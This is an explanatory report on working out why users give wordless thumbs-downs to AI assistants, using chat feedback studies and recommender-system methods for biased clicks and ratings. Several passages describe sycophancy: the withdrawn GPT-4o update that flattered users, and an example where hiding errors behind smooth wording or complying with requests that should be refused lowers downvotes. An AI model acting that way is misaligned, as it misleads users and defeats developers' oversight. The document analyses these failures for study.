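# Inferring the Cause of Unexplained Negative Feedback in Deployed AI Assistants

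## What a downvote without a reason leaves unknown

Unexplained negative feedback is a sign of disapproval, such as a thumbs-down, that gives no reason. AI assistants (chat programs that run on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot) receive a small but steady amount of it because they put thumb buttons next to their responses, and many users press one without writing anything. The developer then knows that a user disliked something, but has to guess what it was and whether the assistant should have done anything differently. A bad guess can do damage because companies train later versions of the assistant on these votes.

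A thumbs-down is explicit feedback, a judgement the user gives on purpose, like a rating or a written complaint. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which somebody infers a judgement, such as rephrasing a request or leaving. Researchers use the two terms inconsistently. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, call a heart emoji that a user attaches to a response "implicit", while *TRACE* (2026), which describes a tool for diagnosing failed sessions, lists an abruptly ended session as explicit. Under the definitions above, the emoji is explicit feedback and the ended session is implicit.

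Implicit signals are far more common than explicit ratings. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 65 presses of the dislike button and 10,337 repeated requests in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, voted on about 0.6% of turns, while about two thirds of conversations contained a follow-up message that researchers could examine for signs of displeasure. But behaviour is ambiguous too. *UXBench* notes that a user who shares a response may like it or may be about to complain about it.

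### From the button to a training run

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an employee of the chip company NVIDIA asked its internal assistant, NVInfo AI, how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has. The assistant replied that it did not have enough information, and the employee pressed thumbs-down. For every response, the system had logged the question, the answer, the reworded question it used for search, the search results, the prompts, the safety check results and the time each component took. It had also logged which of seven specialised "experts" a routing model had chosen. The fault was visible in this last record, because the router had picked the expert on public holidays when it should have picked the one on company policies.

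The engineers used a language model as a judge to look for more such cases. It flagged 140 questions as misrouted, and 32 of them were. The engineers added the 32 corrections to 729 other examples, removed duplicates and trained a smaller router on 60% of what remained. That router sends the vacation question to the right expert.

This is about as well as a thumbs-down can turn out, and it depended on the log. Some records contain less. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, pressing the thumb opens a form that asks what went wrong. Microsoft receives only the thumb unless the user submits the form, which also sends the prompt and response, and the earlier chat if the user agrees. In Anthropic's commercial products, one press stores the entire conversation and the model settings for up to five years, and the company removes the link to the user's ID before using them, according to its *Is my data used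 for model training?*. A vote in ChatGPT can allow OpenAI to train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

Even when a feedback form has a field for a reason, users may leave it blank. AWS's *MessageUsefulnessFeedback*, the specification of a feedback record for an Amazon business assistant, requires a timestamp and a verdict of useful or not useful, but the comment and reason code are optional. Both are also optional in Google Cloud's chatbot-building service. So the typical record is a piece of text with a single positive or negative rating, which developers use in three ways.

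One approach is to sort complaints for review, as NVIDIA did, but this may identify few causes. Of 495 thumbs-downs, Shukla and colleagues attributed 5.25% to routing errors and an estimated 3.2% to bad rewording of the question. They classified the remaining 91.5% as "other".

Another use of this feedback is to compare models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company runs an A/B test before a launch, randomly assigning users to different versions of a system and comparing results such as the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

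The remaining use is to supply reward. An assistant in training is a *policy*, which assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a conversation $x$. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, something scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. People cannot score millions of responses while training runs, so developers first train a *reward model* to predict how highly people will rate a response, then use its predictions as the scores. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides training from human feedback into these two stages, reward modelling and fine-tuning. A reward model can also be used to filter training data, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

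In the standard recipe, paid annotators see two answers to the same question and choose one. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into the chance that an annotator prefers the first:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Anything that adds the same amount to both scores, such as a hard question or an annotator's bad mood, cancels out of this fraction. A lone thumbs-down has no second response to compare against, so the effects of the question, the user's mood and a slow connection stay mixed in with the quality of the response.

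Han and colleagues, at Meta, show what training on single reactions looks like. They assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of history, the latest prompt, the response and a label $s$. The label was 1 if the user had given the response a heart, which happened to roughly one message in a thousand, and 0 otherwise. (A 0 could thus mean dislike, indifference, or a user who never found the button.) They trained the reward model to output a probability $p$ that keeps the following loss small:

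$$-\left[\,s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

The average loss is smallest when $p$ equals the true share of hearts among responses of that type. The policy then generated four candidate responses to each prompt, and the update used the highest-scoring one. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety each scored their own set of prompts, and a penalty kept the policy from drifting far from its starting point.

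A reward model for thumbs-downs works the same way with the sign reversed. It estimates how often users downvote a kind of response, and its loss has no term for the reason. If users downvote one kind because it is wrong and another because it is right but unwelcome, both scores fall and the policy moves away from both. OpenAI added thumbs data as a reward signal in an April 2025 update of its GPT-4o model, which it withdrew within days for flattering users. In its account of the update, OpenAI still defends the signal, saying "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". That is probably true, but a thumbs-down doesn't show what went wrong or whether the response was at fault.

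### The possible causes

The same press of the button can follow from quite different events, and they call for different repairs.

| Cause | What the user met | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | A wrong date, an invented source | Better knowledge or search |
| Misread intent | A good answer to another question | Closer reading, or a question back to the user |
| Missed instruction | A table where the user had asked for a list | Closer attention to the request |
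| Tone or length | Sound content in a tiresome form | A change of style |
| Correct refusal | "I can't help with that", rightly | Nothing, or a better explanation |
| Slow or broken product | A long wait, a lost file | Engineering work outside the model |
| An earlier turn | A harmless reply after the damage was done | A repair to the earlier response |
| Disagreement with a true answer | An unwelcome fact | Nothing, or gentler wording |
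| Accident or mischief | A slip of the thumb, a vote cast in bad faith | Discarding the vote |

In the last five rows, there may have been nothing wrong with the substance of the downvoted response. Some menus of reasons do not cover these cases. The AWS list has codes for answers that are factually wrong, unsafe, badly sourced, incomplete or long-winded, but none for a refusal, a slow product or plain disagreement, so such votes must end up under "not helpful" or "other". *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) used a longer menu, which included "I just disagree with it", for passages that people disliked.

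How common each cause is depends a good deal on the product. Verbosity was the most common of the ten failure types that Hong and colleagues catalogued in their assistant's conversations, many of which were casual. *WildFeedback* (2024) used a language model to classify users' displeasure in chats with ChatGPT. Errors of fact were prominent there, while 9.64% of cases were about tone or the general quality of the interaction, 6.99% were about style, and 4.82% were about expectations no assistant could have met.

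The closest thing to a full count of unexplained downvotes comes from *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which ran a public website where an AI system comments on research papers. Users downvoted 283 of the comments, and a language model guessed the reason for each vote. It classed 38.5% of the comments as false alarms, 17.3% as nitpicks and 15.2% as unreasonable demands for detail, and it attributed another 6.4% to garbled text extraction. It classed 22.3% as correct points that the paper's author had dismissed, although a manual check suggested that some of these were minor as well.

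Labelling by impression like this deserves some suspicion, however, because the model marked only one vote in 283 as unclear. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a language model that was allowed to abstain called about half of users' reactions in one dataset unclear, even with written text to work from. A model that finds a reason for nearly every unexplained vote is probably inventing some of those reasons.

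Asking the user for a reason does not always reveal the cause. Shukla and colleagues report that users' comments sometimes name the wrong one. Users see the symptom but may not know how the system works. For example, the employee who asked about vacation days had no way to know that a router existed.

### The guess as arithmetic

Bayes' rule sets out what a good guess requires. Let $d$ be the downvote, $c$ a possible cause and $x$ everything in the log. Then

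$$P(c \mid d, x) = \frac{P(d \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} P(d \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

$P(c \mid x)$ is how common the condition was before anyone voted, and $P(d \mid c, x)$ is how likely users are to downvote when they encounter it. The denominator sums over all the causes so that the shares add up to one.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two factors interact. Suppose that of 1,000 responses, 50 contain errors, 30 are correct refusals, 200 are too long and 720 are fine, and that users downvote these at rates of 4%, 20%, 1% and 0.5% respectively. The last two columns repeat the calculation for users who cannot notice errors and so downvote wrong answers at the same 0.5% rate as fine ones.

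| Response | Number | Chance of a downvote | Expected downvotes | Share | Expected, errors unnoticed | Share, errors unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 50 | 4% | 2.0 | 15% | 0.25 | 2% |
| Correct refusal | 30 | 20% | 6.0 | 44% | 6.0 | 51% |
| Too long | 200 | 1% | 2.0 | 15% | 2.0 | 17% |
| Fine | 720 | 0.5% | 3.6 | 26% | 3.6 | 30% |
| Total | 1,000 | | 13.6 | 100% | 11.85 | 100% |

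In this example, correct refusals make up 3% of the responses but receive 44% of the downvotes. Fine responses are rarely downvoted, but they are so common that they still account for a quarter of the downvotes. A developer who read each downvote as a report of an error would be wrong about 85% of the time, even though users are eight times as likely to downvote an error as a fine response. These shares depend only on the ratios between the downvote rates, so they would stay the same if every user voted a tenth as often.

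The result depends mostly on the 20% figure for refusals, and the evidence for a figure that high is mixed. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated true answers, false answers and refusals. Refusals without an explanation scored about 1.2 on a five-point satisfaction scale, nearly two points below the average answer. Participants recognised that the false answers were less accurate but still preferred them to no answer. However, in these refusals the AI said it was unable to answer, and people might be more or less satisfied with a refusal on safety grounds.

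By contrast, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses in two large collections of real chats, with no meaningful difference between responses that drew a complaint in the user's next message and responses picked at random. If downvotes followed that pattern, refusals would make up 3% of them in the example, not 44%. However, Nahar and colleagues obtained a rating from everybody, while Liu and colleagues could see only users who wrote another message, and someone who has just been refused may well not write one. Neither study counted thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so a developer would have to measure the rate on its own product.

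A downvote raises the chance that a response contains an error from 5% to 15% if users can spot errors, but lowers it to 2% if they can't (see the columns for unnoticed errors), because they downvote refusals and long answers instead. Real users fall somewhere in between; participants in the refusal experiment rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones on a five-point scale.

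Kongsilp tested the extreme case in simulation. A small language model handled customer-service tasks and trained every night on the attempts that customers appeared to approve of. The simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database behind it, so they could not tell whether the model had carried out their request. A separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had said thank you. In Kongsilp's words, "a reaction carries no information the user did not have". The experiment was about mistaken thanks, but a missing downvote is misleading for the same reason.

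### Why more votes may not help

A larger sample would not show which causes produced the downvotes. With a million responses, the example would yield about 13,600 downvotes, give or take about 120, so the developer would know the overall rate very precisely but would be just as uncertain about the split between causes. Suppose users downvoted errors at 12% and correct refusals at 6.7%. Errors would then supply six downvotes per thousand responses and refusals two. The total would still be 13.6, but a different cause would account for the most downvotes.

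The log can settle that particular question. Refusals are easy to recognise from their text, so the developer can count the downvotes on them separately. The trouble comes with causes that look alike in the log as well. A correct refusal and an over-refusal (declining a request that the assistant could have answered safely) may use the same words. So may a true statement and a false one, to a reader who does not know the subject. For two such causes, Bayes' rule gives

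$$\frac{P(c_1 \mid d, x)}{P(c_2 \mid d, x)} = \frac{P(d \mid c_1, x)}{P(d \mid c_2, x)} \times \frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)}$$

If users downvote both equally often, the first fraction on the right is 1, so a downvote doesn't change the odds. Ten thousand more downvotes wouldn't change them either, because each one also multiplies the odds by 1.

In the invented example, if the developer corrects all 50 errors and the corrected responses draw downvotes at the same rate as fine ones, total downvotes fall from 13.6 to 11.85. They fall to the same 11.85 if the assistant keeps its errors but words them so smoothly that nobody notices. An A/B test on downvotes would rate these two versions equally at any sample size. If the assistant instead complied with the 30 requests it ought to refuse, and this pleased users as much as a fine response does, downvotes would drop to 7.75 with every error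 still in place, and the test would rank this version above the other two.

Information of another kind breaks such a tie. In March 2026 users began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three causes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. All three were changes to the product around the model, and each affected different users at different times. At first Anthropic could hardly tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Anthropic says it was able to find the faults thanks to users who sent reports through the tool's feedback command or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

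## How search and recommender systems separate dislike from other causes

Engineers working on search engines and recommender systems (programs that choose videos, products or posts for a user) had to interpret wordless feedback long before developers of chat assistants did. Most of this feedback is a click or the lack of one, and a user who doesn't click on a result may have rejected it or never looked at it. Engineers learned to tell these cases apart fairly well, partly because they can show the same item to many people in different positions and count the clicks.

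### Not clicked, or not seen

Eye-tracking studies show that people are more likely to look at search results near the top of the page than at those further down. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, describe this with a position-based click model. In its simplest form, users click on a result if they look at it and find it relevant, and the chance that they look depends only on its position:

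$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{examined}) \times P(\text{relevant})$$

Suppose that half of users look at a certain position, and that 40% of users would find the result there relevant. Out of 1,000 users:

| | Would find it relevant | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at it | 200 (these click) | 300 |
| Did not look | 200 | 300 |

The 800 users who don't click include 200 who would have found the result relevant and 500 who never saw it:

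$$P(\text{relevant} \mid \text{no click}) = \frac{0.4 \times (1 - 0.5)}{1 - 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.25 \qquad P(\text{unseen} \mid \text{no click}) = \frac{1 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.625$$

Suppose 40% of results are relevant and users click whenever they look at a relevant result. If half of users look at a given position, only 37.5% of the missing clicks there are rejections, and the rest come from users who never looked. A missing click is even weaker evidence further down the page. If 10% of users look at a position, a missing click lowers the chance that the result is relevant only from 40% to 37.5%.

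Click counts alone cannot supply the two factors. A click rate of 20% fits a result that half of users see and 40% want, but it also fits one that a quarter see and 80% want. Joachims and colleagues separated the factors with an experiment on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with the one at a randomly chosen position among the first 21. Moving a result does not change its relevance, so relevance cancels out when one compares its click rates in the two places:

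$$\frac{P(\text{click at position } r)}{P(\text{click at position } 1)} = \frac{P(\text{examined at } r)}{P(\text{examined at } 1)}$$

They estimated that users looked at the least-viewed of these positions about 12% as often as the top one. They then trained a ranking program on 21 days of clicks and weighted each click by one over the chance that users looked at its position, so a click at the least-viewed position counted about eight times as much as a click at the top. The new program beat the search engine's hand-tuned ranking in a live comparison.

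In their simulations, a ranking program trained on uncorrected clicks hardly improved as it received more of them, while one trained with the correction approached the quality of a program trained on complete manual ratings. This was true even though about a third of the simulated clicks were on irrelevant results. Such random mistakes do little harm in the long run, provided that users who look at a result click more often when it is relevant. The harm comes from errors that favour some positions over others, because collecting more clicks does not remove them.

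### Ratings that go missing for a reason

People choose what to rate, so star ratings can mislead even though they look more informative than clicks. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) points out that people typically watch and rate films they like and rarely rate films they dislike. Statisticians call such ratings "missing not at random", because the chance that a rating is missing depends on what it would have been.

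The researchers demonstrated the damage with a collection of film ratings. They filled in the missing ratings to make a complete table, then hid about 95% of the entries, hiding low ratings more often than high ones. They compared two imaginary recommenders that were right about most films. One wrongly predicted five stars for a batch of one-star films, and the other did the same for a batch of four-star films. The first was worse, with a true average error of 0.102 stars against 0.026 for the second. Judged on the visible ratings, however, it looked much better, with an error of 0.011 against 0.173, because hardly any ratings of the one-star films were still visible.

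The remedy is the weighting that Joachims and colleagues applied to clicks. The *propensity* $P_i$ is the chance that case $i$ turns up in the data. To estimate the average of some quantity $\delta$ over all $N$ cases, the inverse propensity estimator divides each observed value by its propensity:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \text{ observed}} \frac{\delta_i}{P_i}$$

A case with a propensity of 0.1 turns up one time in ten and counts ten times when it does, so on average it counts once.

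In a hypothetical example, 100 people watch a film and 50 of them like it. 40% of those who like it leave a rating, compared with 10% of those who don't. The site receives 20 good ratings and 5 bad ones, so it looks as if 20% of viewers disliked the film. If $\delta$ is 1 for a bad rating and 0 for a good one, the five bad ratings count as 5 / 0.1 = 50 people, which gives the correct share of 50%.

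The estimate depends on accurate propensities. Schnabel and colleagues show that if engineers use a wrong value $\hat{P}_i$ in place of the true propensity $P_i$, each case counts on average $P_i / \hat{P}_i$ times instead of once. In the example, engineers who believed that 20% of unhappy viewers leave a rating would conclude that 25 people disliked the film, while engineers who believed 5% would conclude that all 100 did.

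Very small propensities make estimates unreliable even when the propensities are exactly right. Suppose 50 of 100 viewers are unhappy, and each unhappy viewer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving a rating. About 95% of the time, none of the 50 leaves one, and the estimate is zero. The rest of the time, there is usually one bad rating, and the estimate is 1,000 unhappy viewers. These estimates average 50, but each is far off. A common fix, which Joachims and colleagues tested, is to raise every propensity below some threshold to that threshold. The estimate is then slightly wrong on average but varies much less. In their simulations, overestimating small propensities did tolerable harm, but underestimating them could do a lot.

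Weighting can't correct for people who never give feedback, because they leave no feedback to weight. There may be many such people. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that, among 27,000 users of the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, about 29% had given negative feedback on at least one video. The other 71% may have been content, or they may not be people who use feedback buttons.

Engineers also have to estimate the propensities. Schnabel and colleagues used Yahoo data in which 15,400 users had rated songs of their own choosing, and 5,400 of them had also rated ten songs picked at random. Comparing the two kinds of rating shows how much more often people volunteer a high rating than a low one. The researchers used 5% of the random ratings to estimate the propensities and tested their predictions on the rest, where weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. In a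 simulated coat shop, they estimated the propensities from facts about the shoppers and the coats, without any random ratings. Weighting reduced the error less there, from 1.202 to 1.093, although the two datasets also differ in other ways. The method used for the coats also assumes that no hidden factor influences who rates what. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) addresses hidden factors by adding a few randomly collected ratings, which it describes as costly and small in scale.

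Companies have used these corrections in large products. *USM* (2024) describes a model that TikTok trained on user surveys, correcting for which videos people had been shown and which people had answered. After TikTok launched the model, reports of videos fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

### What a dislike button can teach

Pressing a dislike button shows that the user noticed the item, but not why they disliked it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback*, give the example of someone who keeps disliking horror films because of the jump scares but enjoys psychological horror. A system that has only the dislikes may stop recommending horror altogether.

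One way round this is to train on the dislike without diagnosing it. Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, tried this at Google, on a short-form content platform with billions of users that they do not name. Their model summarises a user's history as a state $s$ and gives each item $y$ a probability $p(y \mid s)$ of being recommended. Such models usually learn only to make items that users liked more probable. Wang and colleagues added a "not-to-recommend" term for items that users disliked:

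$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{liked}} r_i \log p(y_i \mid s_i) \; - \sum_{\text{disliked}} w_i \log\bigl(1 - p(y_i \mid s_i)\bigr)$$

Here $r_i$ and $w_i$ are weights that engineers choose. Disliked items have a separate term because the slope of $\log p$ is $1/p$. If the first term were used for them with a negative weight, the push against an item would grow without limit as its probability approached zero, and in a catalogue this large almost every probability is close to zero. The slope of the new term stays near 1 at such probabilities.

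On the platform's homepage, the new model reduced the dislike rate by 2.44% compared with a model that ignored dislikes. Users' repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.60%. Supplying dislikes only as background information about the user, without training the model to avoid the disliked items, reduced the dislike rate by 0.34%, which was not statistically significant. A simple rule that deleted disliked items from the user's history reduced it by 0.84%. With the new model, the number of users who dismissed an item also fell by 2.05%, although the model was not trained on dismissals. This makes it more likely that the recommendations improved, and not just that users became less inclined to press the dislike button.

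The team also simulated 2,000 users who each moved through a feed and either disliked the fiftieth item or did not. With the new training, a dislike reduced recommendations from the same content cluster by 60.8% and from the same creator by 64.1%. The model therefore did not distinguish between an objection to the content and an objection to the creator, and it cut back on some items that the user might have liked. This seems to have done little harm in practice. In the platform's full-screen feed, viewing that another model classed as satisfied did not change, while viewing it classed as unsatisfied fell by 0.35%.

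Similar items fell by 60% in the simulation, but dislikes fell by only 2.44% in the live system. One reason for the gap is that the simulation tested a single component against a baseline that ignored dislikes, whereas other parts of the live system already reacted to them. Another may be that people's new dislikes rarely resemble their earlier ones. *CoNRec* (2026), which uses language models to predict what users will reject, found that the next disliked item belonged to the user's main area of dislike only 7% of the time. The user's four main areas together covered 17% of next dislikes, and 48% when the researchers looked a week ahead. A single dislike is therefore weak evidence of a lasting aversion. Recommenders also get few chances to correct a mistaken diagnosis because they typically remove a disliked item for good, as *CoNRec* notes.

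Skips are harder to interpret than dislikes. *Understanding and Modeling Passive-Negative Feedback for Short-video Sequential Recommendation* (2023) found that skipped videos came from mostly the same categories as watched ones, so simply treating a skip as a rejection worked badly. Wang and colleagues nevertheless raised their measure of overall enjoyment by 0.40% by adding skips as negative examples. A skip may be a reasonable guide to whether someone wants a particular video but a poor one to their interest in its subject.

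### Do the controls work?

Unlike Wang and colleagues, who could change the recommender, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube from the outside in *Does This Button Work?*, a study for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer a version of the button, and each version sent YouTube a different message. One version was a placebo that sent nothing, in case people who reject a video change their viewing anyway. Another group had no button.

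Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covered 22,722 participants between December 2021 and June 2022, of whom 6,147 rejected a total of 30,314 videos. Research assistants reviewed 44,434 pairs of a rejected video and a later recommendation, and marked the recommendation as bad if the two videos were similar. Tubefilter (2022) reports the rates for each version of the button, and Mozilla gives the share of bad recommendations that each version prevented.

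| Message the button sent | Bad recommendations, as a share of pairs | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None (placebo) | 39% | |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

Mozilla calculated the rates over pairs of videos, though Tubefilter describes them as shares of participants. For most of the study, a model chose the pairs to cover a wide range of risk, so the 39% is not the rate in an ordinary feed. The differences between the rows are more meaningful because participants were randomly assigned their buttons.

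"Don't recommend channel" was the most effective message and the least ambiguous. It specifies the channel, so YouTube does not have to infer what the user objects to, whereas a dislike could be about the channel, the subject or that one video. Mozilla recommended naming controls after what they do, such as blocking future recommendations on a topic.

Mozilla's assistants faced the same ambiguity when they judged which videos were similar. In one example, a user removed a video about what happened to the bones of a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week. A week later, YouTube recommended one about a father who ate 25 packs of silica gel. That is a bad recommendation if the user was tired of the format, but not if they objected to something specific to the first video. Mozilla concedes that one press should perhaps not suppress a whole topic, so some of the recommendations it counted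 as failures may have been reasonable guesses.

The 2022 YouTube figures may also be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits of TikTok after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly.

More recent evidence from TikTok is more favorable to the buttons. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts on simulated phones. They trained an account to receive videos on a topic, then made copies of it by sending TikTok the same viewing history from new accounts. Apart from TikTok's own randomness, any later difference between the copies' feeds would come from what each account did next. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked each one "Not Interested". The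 last figure was about the same as for accounts with no history.

Those last accounts each saw 200 videos, so each pressed the button only about ten times. But all of these presses were on cooking videos, and repeated presses can reveal what the rejected videos have in common, which a single press cannot. Real users are less consistent. Over 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button worked better than skipping in ten and no better in five. When accounts that had been skipping a topic started to watch it again, it returned to their feeds in 11 of the 15 runs. That is hard to call a fault, since a person who starts watching cooking videos again may well want more of them.

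### Language models that guess the reason

Since 2025, researchers have used language models to infer why somebody rejected an item. *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, describes such a system for Tencent News, a Chinese news and video service where explicit signals such as dislikes make up about 0.3% of interactions. In the paper's example, a woman likes videos about food and about animals, and a conventional recommender sends her a video of an outdoor barbecue because it matches her interest in food. She is horrified because the meat is rabbit, so removing all food videos from her feed would be the wrong response.

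The system has three parts, all built on language models. One describes the user's interests and sensitivities from past viewing, another describes the video, and the last predicts whether the user will reject the video and for what type of reason. The types are dull content, disturbing images, and content with negative events, vulgarity or clashing values. The researchers had about 1,000 dislikes with reasons written by the users. On explicit feedback, the system named the right type 65.4% of the time, compared with 56.8% for the general-purpose GPT-4o. For videos that users had quickly skipped, its score was 54.3%. That figure is less trustworthy because no user had explained a skip. GPT-4o supplied the reasons and people checked them, so the score measures agreement with GPT-4o's checked guesses.

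In a live test, the researchers used the system to filter out videos it predicted users would reject. The dislike rate fell from 0.61% to 0.35%, and quick skips fell from 23.7% to 14.3%. These effects are much larger than those Wang and colleagues found, but the paper describes a comparison for "selected users" over a few days and does not mention random assignment. The test also provides little evidence about why users reject videos, because a filter can work by correctly predicting a rejection even if it is wrong about the reason.

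Meta asked users directly why they disliked a post. According to *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), pressing "Show Less" doesn't reveal whether a user objects to the topic, the creator or the tone. Meta had a language model read each post and write a few possible reasons, which appeared as buttons next to standard ones such as "spam". The buttons written by the model received 76% of the taps.

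Xu and colleagues then ran a randomised test over several months with adults in the United States and Canada. Adding the tailored buttons alone made no significant difference to how often people disliked or dismissed posts. When Meta also used a language model to re-rank the feed according to the reasons people had given, dislikes fell by 2.74% and dismissals by 1.70%. Meta's existing ranking model could not have done this well, because it predicted "Show Less" about as often for posts that matched a user's stated preferences as for posts that went against them. The main limitation, as usual, is that few people press any feedback buttons.

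Questionnaires can get some users to say whether they are satisfied. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video recommender trained on such answers. In a seven-day A/B test, satisfied answers, viewing and likes increased, and dissatisfied answers fell.

### How far the comparison with chat goes

The click model applies to chat with one change: the user has to think of voting, not just look at the response. Suppose 20% of responses disappoint the user and 1% of users consider pressing a thumb. Even if every disappointed user in that 1% presses thumbs-down, a response without a thumbs-down still has a 19.8% chance of having disappointed the user. Counting silence as approval is the same mistake as counting every missing click on a search result as a rejection, but in the opposite direction.

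The chance of a vote is harder to measure in chat. Joachims and colleagues weighted individual clicks instead of estimating an average score for each result, so they did not need many people to type the same query. But they did need to move results between positions, and a chat window usually contains only one response, which has no other position to move to. The closest equivalent to Yahoo's random songs would be asking a random sample of users to rate a response. Without a similar method, the weights are large and uncertain. At Cider Chat's voting rate of 0.6%, each vote stands for about 167 turns, and if some kinds of user vote at a rate of 0.1%, each of their votes should count for 1,000 turns.

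Most chat responses are also seen by only one person. A video may be shown to thousands of people, so a platform can calculate its dislike rate and compare it with the rates of other videos by the same creator. A single chat response has a downvote rate of either 0% or 100%, so the developer has to group it with responses that seem similar to learn more. Chat responses have no equivalent of a creator to group them by. The developer could group them by length, tone or accuracy, but these often vary together.

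Recommenders and assistants differ most in what they can do after the diagnosis. A recommender can drop the item and show another from its catalogue, so a mistake does little harm. When Chen and colleagues tested their predictions of quick skips on past data, users had not skipped about six in ten of the videos that the system flagged. Such errors are tolerable in a feed because users don't miss videos they never knew about. An assistant still has to answer the question. Training it to avoid one response makes other responses more likely, and nobody may ever have rated those. In the NVIDIA case, a downvote could have taught the assistant to stop admitting that it had no answer, but could not have taught it how many vacation days there are.

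Training a shared assistant on votes also has wider side effects, because it changes the assistant for everyone, including people who liked the response. Wang and colleagues' model, by contrast, uses each user's history, so it can steer one person away from a video and still recommend it to others.

Meta's tailored buttons look easier to transfer to chat. Instead of using a fixed menu, a language model could read a response and offer reasons that fit it, such as "too long" or "not what I asked". But users can only choose reasons they are aware of. This creates a problem for chat that a video feed does not have, and weighting cannot fix it. Joachims and colleagues define relevance by the user's own judgement, so if they correct perfectly for everything people did not see or rate, they recover exactly what they wanted to know. In chat, the same correction would show how many users would downvote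 a response if all of them voted, not whether the response was right. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, no votes were missing, and users still rated false answers above no answer.

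## Reading the reason from the surrounding conversation

Unlike someone who skips a recommended video, a person who dislikes an assistant's answer usually still needs one and may ask again. Microsoft says that people give its Copilot chatbot feedback in their messages as well as through clicks and ratings. The user's next message may therefore contain the reason missing from a thumbs-down. For example, the user might write, "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday."

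Liu and colleagues sort such messages into four types, using a scheme from earlier work by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend.

| Type of message | Example | What a developer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "By house, I mean apartments" | What the assistant misread, by comparing the two requests |
| Complaint with a correction | "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" | The fault and the fix |
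| Complaint without a correction | "That is incorrect" | That the user thinks something is wrong |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure?" | That the user doubts something or finds it incomplete |

Liu and colleagues call all four types implicit feedback, although written complaints count as explicit under the definitions used here.

A message can look like a correction without pointing to a fault. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been a good answer to the original question. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to judge whether each complaint in a set of real chats should change the answer for everybody who asks the same question. It judged that 47.9% of them should, and a human annotator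 who reviewed 165 of its verdicts agreed with 86%. So about half of the complaints in those chats described what one person wanted. A developer who trained a shared assistant on all of them would be applying individual preferences to every user.

### How a classifier finds the complaint

The developer usually gives a language model the whole conversation, a definition of each type and a few labelled examples, and asks it to label every user message after the first as one of the types or as ordinary conversation. The developer then attaches each complaint to the response just before it. This assumes the complaint is about that response, but users sometimes complain about something further back, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

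To test this method, Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand. Of these, 75 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots, and 34 from WildChat, which recorded people using ChatGPT for everyday tasks. Two annotators independently labelled about half of the conversations, and they sometimes disagreed about what kind of complaint a message was. Their Cohen's kappa for the exact type was 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

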